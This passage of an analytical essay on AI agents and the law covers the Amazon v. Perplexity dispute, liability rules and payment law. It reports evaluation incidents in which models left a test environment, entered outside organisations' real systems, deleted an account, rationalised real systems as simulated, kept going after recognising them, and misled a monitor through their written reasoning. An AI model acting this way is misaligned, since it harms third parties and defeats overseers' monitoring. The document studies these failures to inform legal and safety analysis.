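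A language-model agent often gains access to a new environment while the program itself stays where it is. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) describes a typical case, the AI assistant in Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Comet runs on the user's computer, and only the browser communicates with Amazon. When the user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next.

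The owner of a Telescript computer knew that a program had arrived and whom it represented. Amazon, by contrast, receives requests from a customer's browser, and Perplexity chose not to add the label that would show an AI agent was active. Today's agents can therefore enter far more places than mobile agents could, and the owners of those places may not know the agents are there.

### What a new environment changes

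Moving to a new environment can undermine a limit in three ways. First, the same action can have different effects. Deleting emails in a test inbox does no harm, which is partly why Summer Yue's agent seemed safe until she connected it to her real inbox. The same instruction to wait for her approval mattered much more there.

An agent may also be wrong about which environment it is in. The agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would affect only the test environment, but it destroyed the live database. Such an error is worse than misreading a price because it can make every later step wrong too.

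Finally, the new environment may belong to someone else, and the agent needs their permission too. The laptop firm can allow its agent to visit a supplier's website, but it cannot consent on the supplier's behalf. An order for suitable laptops at $950 could be what the firm wanted and still break the supplier's ban on automated purchasing.

### Security tests with an open connection

All three problems occurred together in a series of tests at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Developers test how well their models can attack computers to judge the risk before release. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find hidden information. The assignment to break in applies only inside the exercise.

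Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which models could reach the internet, although their prompts said they were in a simulation without internet access. This happened because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that had built the exercises. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, where the model reached several hundred rows of live data.

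Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had left a test environment and accessed another company's systems.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate may understate how often a model leaves an exercise when it has a reason to. In two of the three incidents, the model looked elsewhere after it could not reach its assigned target or find the information there, and most runs may never have met such an obstacle.

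In September Anthropic published a much longer follow-up, which added a fourth incident from January 2026. Its first search had missed the record of that run. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as serious. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it searched for other machines and entered one that belonged to a stranger.

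### How the models responded to signs of reality

The four models saw different evidence in different exercises, so their responses are not a controlled comparison. To learn more, Anthropic restarted three of the incidents from partway through, changed what the model saw, and recorded what it did next.

| Model | What its reasoning concluded | What it did in the incident | What stopped it in reruns |
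|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Continued | An explicit statement that access was forbidden |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was a simulation | Continued | An unambiguous statement that the system was real, or a fresh reminder of the task's limits |
| Internal research model | The internet was a replica, and later that one company was real | Stopped after recognising the company | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
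| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The other machines belonged to the exercise | Tried to quit, then continued | Anthropic did not rerun this incident |

Opus 4.7 misjudged what it was permitted to do more than whether the site was real. The fictional company in its exercise had almost the same name as a real one, and the model found the real company's website. It identified the site as having real users but concluded that it must be part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. In one run it downloaded user records and deleted an account. During reruns, it answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation. When asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live systems, it acknowledged every time that it had none.

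More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. Opus 4.7 continued to interact with the site in about 69% of unmodified reruns and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was only reading. A direct note from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

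Mythos 5 is the most troubling case. Early in its run, it reasoned that if it were on the real internet, its plan would be an attack and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that it was in a simulation and went ahead. It affected 15 outside systems and entered a security company's live database. When Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

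Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. When it was about to commit to its plan, signs of a real system made it more likely to mention that the target might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise in roughly 45% of reruns, the same as before. A line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

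The research model stopped on its own after recognising a real company, but when Anthropic reran that moment, it backed away within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It stopped much more readily when told that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun with that instruction, it quit within four turns of losing its target.

### Honest mistakes and convenient ones

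In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The models had acted on false information in the prompt. In agency law, this would be a mistake of fact that led the models to exceed their authority.

By September Anthropic had changed its view. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. It now faulted them for biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and for recklessness in pursuing the task. The revision deserves weight partly because it is less flattering to Anthropic than the original explanation.

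Mythos 5 may not have known that the systems it reached were real. Anthropic used tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words, and found some hints of doubt that did not appear in the model's written reasoning, but it treats these as weak evidence. But a court judging the model's authority would only need to ask what the model could reasonably believe. At the start of a run, the prompt said there was no internet access, so it was fairly reasonable to treat every reachable machine as part of the exercise. That was no longer reasonable after the model had spent hundreds of steps dealing with real businesses.

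Reminders also wore off quickly. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the latest thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. The reminder was still in the prompt, so the drop was not caused by a summary leaving it out.

Training may have encouraged models to mistake real environments for simulations. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and in a small share of training runs Mythos 5 justified risky actions, such as using a colleague's payment card, by reasoning, correctly, that nothing was real. Anthropic suspects that its models may have become too ready to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. It also found that Mythos 5 had missed some training that rewards a model for accepting that a task is impossible.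 Anthropic had left this training out partly because of concerns that it made the model lazy, and now calls the omission a mistake.

Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the situation, but not well enough to trust without other protection. In 150 simulated exercises that the models could not complete within the rules, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The program running these exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models took such actions only when they had correctly concluded that the environment was fake. It is therefore hard to estimate from these figures how often this would happen on the real internet.

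### The people who set up the tests

One could object that people caused these incidents and the models only exposed their errors. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* admits that its engineers chose a fictional company name that matched a real domain and didn't notice the match. Models from several of its customers then mistook that domain for part of the exercise, which suggests that the setup was a common cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly attributes the problem to the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner built all four of Anthropic's faulty exercises.

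The instructions were also poor. Professional security testers normally agree in writing which systems they may attack. Anthropic says that none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope. Irregular says that the instructions for the exercise with the overlapping name included the target's internal addresses. Both accounts can be right, because telling a model where its target is does not forbid it to look elsewhere. A careful human tester would probably have inferred that limit, but the instructions could have stated it.

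This reply is convincing about how the models got out. It is weaker about what they did afterwards, because models given the same false statement about internet access behaved quite differently. The research model tested at length whether the internet was real, while Mythos 5 never did so systematically. The poor setup is to blame for Opus 4.7 first reaching a real company, but it does not excuse the model for continuing after it had recognised that the company was real.

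Better preparation will not always keep an agent away from real systems, either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given it internet access. Ordinary purchasing agents need internet access all the time, and Irregular argues that some tests also need it to be realistic.

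### A customer's permission and Amazon's

In the security tests, nobody had permission from the organisations whose systems the models entered. The dispute over Perplexity's shopping assistant is harder because the customer has an account and wants the agent to use it, but the website's owner does not want the agent to.

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity went ahead, and in November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Comet's assistant from Amazon customers' accounts. It found strong evidence that Perplexity entered those accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's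 Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* explains that the court relied on an earlier Facebook case, in which users' consent was not enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August but did not decide whose permission counts. The anti-hacking law applies only to someone who "accesses" a computer. Smith reasoned that the law refers to access by people and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". On the facts so far, the customer, not Perplexity, entered Amazon's computers with the assistant's help.

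Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at the checkout. Amazon replied that Safari does not decide what to do next, while Perplexity's servers direct the assistant through the store. This is the central disagreement. The comparison with Safari becomes less persuasive as the agent makes more of the choices. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes a related objection from the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, that the decision "creates profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent.

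The Ninth Circuit's decision is also narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the judges worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability and expressly declined to create a new legal regime for AI agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

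Amazon then turned from hacking law to contract law, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon had just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

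If those conditions are enforceable, a customer cannot cancel them by giving an agent permission. But they bind the customer, and a shop has little to gain from suing its own shoppers. To succeed against Perplexity, Amazon would need to show something more, such as that Perplexity itself accepted terms or induced customers to break theirs. Amazon also has commercial reasons to object, since it has launched its own shopping agents and complains that outside agents bypass its personalised recommendations. These motives do not remove an owner's right to set conditions, though they may make a court or a competition authority less sympathetic.

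### Authority rulings and technical boundaries

Supporters of the tool view can cite the Ninth Circuit, which treated the assistant's visit as its user's act. In the security tests, the same approach would attribute the models' acts to Anthropic, and perhaps also to Irregular, which controlled the environment. However, the anti-hacking law requires intentional access, and Anthropic thought its models had no internet connection. Attributing the models' acts to Anthropic would not show that it intended them, so the outside organisations would probably have a better claim in negligence than under that law.

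Agency law would most naturally treat Anthropic as the principal, because it ran the models and gave them their task. Anthropic authorised attacks on simulated machines, but it could not have authorised entry to a stranger's system, because only the stranger could give that permission. Apparent authority would not apply, since the outside organisations never dealt with the models or relied on any appearance of permission. A court could therefore rule fairly easily that the models exceeded their authority, but the ruling would have come too late to prevent the intrusions. Two of the three organisations in the July report had not noticed the intrusion when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

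Kolt's case for visibility is well supported here, because detailed records allowed Anthropic to discover what had happened. But records are useful only if the monitor reads them critically. A monitoring program that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 incident flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too. When the model's written reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

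Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended. Everyone involved thought this technical boundary was in place, and the models were told so in the prompt, which gave them a reason to treat real systems as legitimate targets. The laptop firm should therefore check from the outside what its agent can reach, for instance by trying to place a real order from the practice site before the agent does. Once the agent needs the open web, the firm can restrict it to a list of approved suppliers.

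Such a list enforces the firm's limits but not the suppliers'. The firm's gateway cannot detect whether a website's owner welcomes agents unless the owner says so in a form that software can read. The owner can block agents itself, as Amazon did with Muse without waiting for a court, but this is harder when agents look like ordinary customers. According to the district court, Amazon's employees spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. A label identifying the assistant would have saved most of that work, but Perplexity had little reason to provide one because it would also have let Amazon shut the assistant out.

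## Who should bear the loss when no person was at fault?

Suppose the laptop firm chose an agent with a good safety record, gave it clear instructions and tried it on small orders first. The developer tested its model thoroughly, and the supplier's listing was accurate. The agent still misreads the listing, as in variant B, and spends $95,000 on laptops that cannot run the firm's software. If the firm can resell them for only $70,000, it loses $25,000 even though the firm, the developer and the supplier all acted sensibly.

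A ruling on whether the contract binds the firm determines only whether the firm or the supplier bears the loss first. Whichever bears it can then try to pass it to someone else.

### Who could carry the loss

A firm that uses a software agent has a lot of control over the loss, because it decides what to delegate and how much the agent can spend. It also benefits from cheaper purchasing. But it can't inspect the model, and a consumer using a shopping app can do even less to prevent a loss.

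The deployer is the company that turns a model into a purchasing agent and runs it. It chooses the harness, which can affect overstepping more than the model does. It can also foresee errors that no single customer would expect, because it can see what goes wrong across all its customers.

Only the developer can retrain the model, and it can spread small losses over millions of users through its prices. However, it knows nothing about this firm's accounting software. The companies that provide an agent's tools usually know even less about the firm, but they can sometimes prevent a loss with a simple change, such as the delay Railway added to deletions.

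An outsider has the least reason to bear the loss. The supplier at least wanted the sale and can sometimes spot a strange order. Outsiders such as the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered during security tests hadn't agreed to anything or gained from it.

Insurance could spread the cost, but an insurer has to estimate how often agents fail and how much each failure costs, and the failure rates in the benchmarks vary too widely to be a good guide. One flaw in a popular model could also cause losses at thousands of firms in the same week, which is harder to insure than thousands of unrelated accidents. The risk of simultaneous losses also weakens the argument that developers should pay because they are large.

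### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a person pays for harm they caused by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. Under strict liability, a person pays even if they took reasonable care.

Suppose an agent makes a $15,000 error in one of every 2,000 orders. The expected loss is $15,000 ÷ 2,000, or $7.50 per order. If the only way to catch the errors is a human check that costs $20 per order, a reasonable firm could skip it. Negligence law then leaves the $15,000 loss with whoever happened to suffer it.

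A strictly liable developer would have to pay the $15,000. It still wouldn't pay for the $20 check, but it would have a reason to look for a cheaper one, even if no court would have blamed it for not finding one. It would also raise its price by about $7.50 per order, so customers who gain less than that from using the agent would stop using it. The main objection to strict liability is that customers have less reason to be careful if they know the developer will pay.

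Whether anyone was at fault also depends on which precautions people know about. Xu and colleagues, for example, compare each action with the user's original request. As easy-to-run checks like this become common, a deployer that leaves them out will struggle to argue that variant C was nobody's fault.

### How Ayres and Balkin would judge agents without intentions

Some legal rules depend on what a person intended or knew. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that these rules could leave no one liable for harm that software causes, because current programs do not have intentions as people do. They propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or apply a standard of conduct that ignores state of mind. The law often considers a person's actual state of mind to protect liberty.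 For example, a speaker who could be punished for an innocent mistake might stay silent. Ayres and Balkin argue that today's programs have no such liberty to protect.

Users would be liable for what a program does on their behalf, companies for careless design, training or supervision, and hosts for offering a program that a reasonable person would know might cause harm. Nobody could lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

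Ayres and Balkin apply this to a chatbot that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. They compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it does not research a subject before writing. A court would ask whether its designers took reasonable care over training data, filters, testing and updates. If different companies trained the model, adapted it and offered it to the public, each company's duty would depend on its role.

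The proposal deals well with missing intentions but gives less guidance on losses without fault. In variant B, a court could compare the agent's reading of the listing with a careful human buyer's and find that the agent fell short. Or it could ask whether people designed and tested the agent with reasonable care, and find that they all had. Ayres and Balkin's text supports both approaches. They write that people who use AI should be responsible for harm "when the risks of using the technology are realized", but they also restate their standards as requirements of reasonable care by designers and users.

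The principle that using software should not lower the duty of care favours comparing the agent with a human buyer. A brokerage that replaced its staff with software should then owe the same compensation for a misread listing as before.

Gervais and Nay (2026) are more willing to speak of intention. Their paper, *The Phantom Agent*, proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose.

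### The defence that California removed

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). According to an analysis for the Legislature, defendants can sometimes escape liability when an independent force breaks the chain between their conduct and the harm. Without this rule, they might have argued that an autonomous program was such a force.

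AB 316 does not make anyone strictly liable. The plaintiff still must prove negligence or some other ground for the claim, and the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer that took reasonable care can therefore win a negligence case without mentioning the program's autonomy.

The difficult cases will be those where a developer argues that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. The statute allows that argument, though it can sound much like the argument the statute bars. Published research should make it less convincing for common failures. Given the studies of delegation, for example, a developer could hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen a sub-agent losing a price limit.

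### The European product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes strict liability for defective products and expressly includes software. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Products that reach the market earlier remain under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

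According to the recitals to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which give the reasons for the new rules, software counts as a product even if the customer only reaches it through the cloud. Developers count as manufacturers, and so does a company that sells another developer's agent under its own brand. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

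The directive covers products that keep learning after sale. Suppose a household agent learns from its user's praise to reorder medicines quickly, stops checking ingredients and buys one that makes the user ill. A court must consider the agent's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within its control.

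Learning may also bring older agents under the new rules. Under the recitals, a product that changes substantially through continuous learning is treated as reaching the market when the change happens. An agent already on sale in November 2026 could apparently come under the directive this way, though not every saved preference would be a substantial change.

Manufacturers are still not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to discover the defect while the product was under their control. Member states can limit or remove this defence, so the result could differ between countries.

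Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, claimants may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person.

These protections cover only human beings, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. The European Union excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. Someone whose defective agent erased their family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them, but PocketOS could not have claimed for its customer database. The recitals also exclude pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to property or data.

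The laptop firm has no claim under the directive because it is a company, it lost only money, and the directive defines a defect as a lack of safety, not poor performance.

### The proposal the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have made fault easier to prove in claims not based on a contract by introducing disclosure duties and rebuttable presumptions, which a court accepts unless the defendant disproves them (Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive*, 2025). In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement among member states (Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It officially did so that October (European Parliament's *AI liability directive*).

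Members of the European Parliament still disagree about the withdrawal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called it a big mistake. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But rules about what companies must do before any harm occurs do not necessarily provide compensation for it. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development, which would be relevant to incidents like the intrusions during Anthropic's tests.

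Reviving the old proposal would help people who cannot prove what a company did wrong, but it would do little for the laptop firm in variant B if the company did nothing wrong.

### Caps in contracts

Because the laptop firm has no claim under the directive, it depends mainly on its contract with the deployer. Suppose the deployer promised that its agent would respect price limits, but capped its liability at one year's fees of $6,000. In variant A the firm could recover at most $6,000 of its $15,000 overspend. A deployer can't guarantee purchases of any size for $6,000 a year, so although the cap seems harsh, a firm that wants better protection will probably have to pay more.

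Contracts can also divide losses among the companies behind an agent. Under the European directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree not to recover compensation from that company. Such an agreement does not affect the injured person's claim.

### When a shopper's agent spends too much

Payment law may give consumers another remedy, because it limits their losses from unauthorised payments. Suppose a shopper gives an agent her debit card and tells it to spend at most $1,000 on a laptop, but it spends $1,150. American payment law may still treat the payment as authorised, even though it exceeded her limit.

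Regulation E, the federal rule on debit cards and bank transfers, limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised payment to $50 if she reports it within two business days and usually to $500 after that. But according to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law presumes that a payment is authorised if the consumer gave an agent her credentials, even when the agent went beyond what she intended. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants fight payment disputes, traces this to the regulator's official reading of the rule. Under that reading, someone who lends a card to a relative must pay for whatever the relative buys until she tells the bank to stop. The regulator has not said whether software counts as a person for this purpose.

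Another obstacle for the shopper is that an unauthorised payment must bring her no benefit, and she now has a laptop.

Regulation Z limits her loss from unauthorised credit card payments to $50, but it treats a payment as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. Her private $1,000 limit may therefore protect her no better than the firm's limit protects it against its usual supplier. Goodwin adds that credit card law separately lets consumers dispute some purchases of goods.

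*New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) warns that AI purchases could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E. *Agentic commerce is coming* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) argues that the rule gives no clear answer when an agent orders the wrong item, which could discourage consumers from using agents.

Banks and card networks are using their own terms to try to settle who bears the loss. Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 require agent platforms to follow the cardholder's criteria but make the cardholder responsible for whatever the platform does, Chargeflow reports. Visa can disqualify a platform that breaks the rules, but that does not refund the shopper. JPMorgan, Citibank, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens have changed their terms so that customers who authorise an agent bear its errors, according to Qué!'s *JPMorgan, Citibank y Bank of America avisan* (2026). If a court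 decided that such payments were unauthorised under Regulation E, the banks' terms should not override the federal limits on customers' liability.

Hong (2026) reports in *'You don't want rogue agents'* that JPMorgan has gone further and blocked outside agents from customers' accounts. This avoids some disputes over who pays, but it also keeps customers from using agents that would have followed their instructions.

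In the United Kingdom, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the way they agreed with their payment provider. This test, which the UK took from EU law, does not settle whether a general instruction to shop covers a purchase that breaks the price limit. The Treasury closed its consultation on agent payments in October 2026 and had published no response by mid-November.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act could at least make it easier to establish what the shopper allowed. According to Chargeflow, agent providers would have to let consumers choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a set price) or none. A provider with a conflict of interest would always have to disclose it and ask for confirmation. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Parliament and the member states' governments have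 yet to take positions on the proposal.

### The laptop order under these rules

The shopper's protections don't extend to the firm if it pays from a business bank account. Its position, and the supplier's, would be roughly as follows:

| Variant | If the order binds the firm | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A: the agent pays $1,150 per laptop | The firm overspends by $15,000 and can claim from the deployer only if the contract allows it | The supplier bears its delivery costs and has no contract with the deployer |
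| B: the agent buys unsuitable laptops | The firm loses $25,000 on resale and has a weaker contract claim, unless the deployer promised accurate purchasing | The supplier takes the laptops back and bears its costs |
| C: a sub-agent never receives the price limit | The firm overspends by $15,000 but can point to a specific failure in the deployer's harness | The supplier is in the same position as in A |

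If the firm runs the agent itself, it has no deployer to claim from in any of these cases. It could sue the developer for negligence, but would have to prove carelessness. American courts also generally reject negligence claims for purely financial loss when the parties have no contract or special relationship. The supplier would face the same problem if it sued the developer. In California, AB 316 would stop the developer from blaming the agent's autonomy, but would not remove either obstacle.

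The losses most likely to go uncompensated are therefore the ordinary ones, where a business pays too much, buys the wrong thing or ships goods that nobody has to pay for. Insurance could help if a firm can find a policy that covers its own agent's mistakes. The European directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, though the Commission must report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance. Such insurance would not normally pay the laptop firm's $25,000, because it covers what a manufacturer owes, and the manufacturer owes the firm nothing under the directive.
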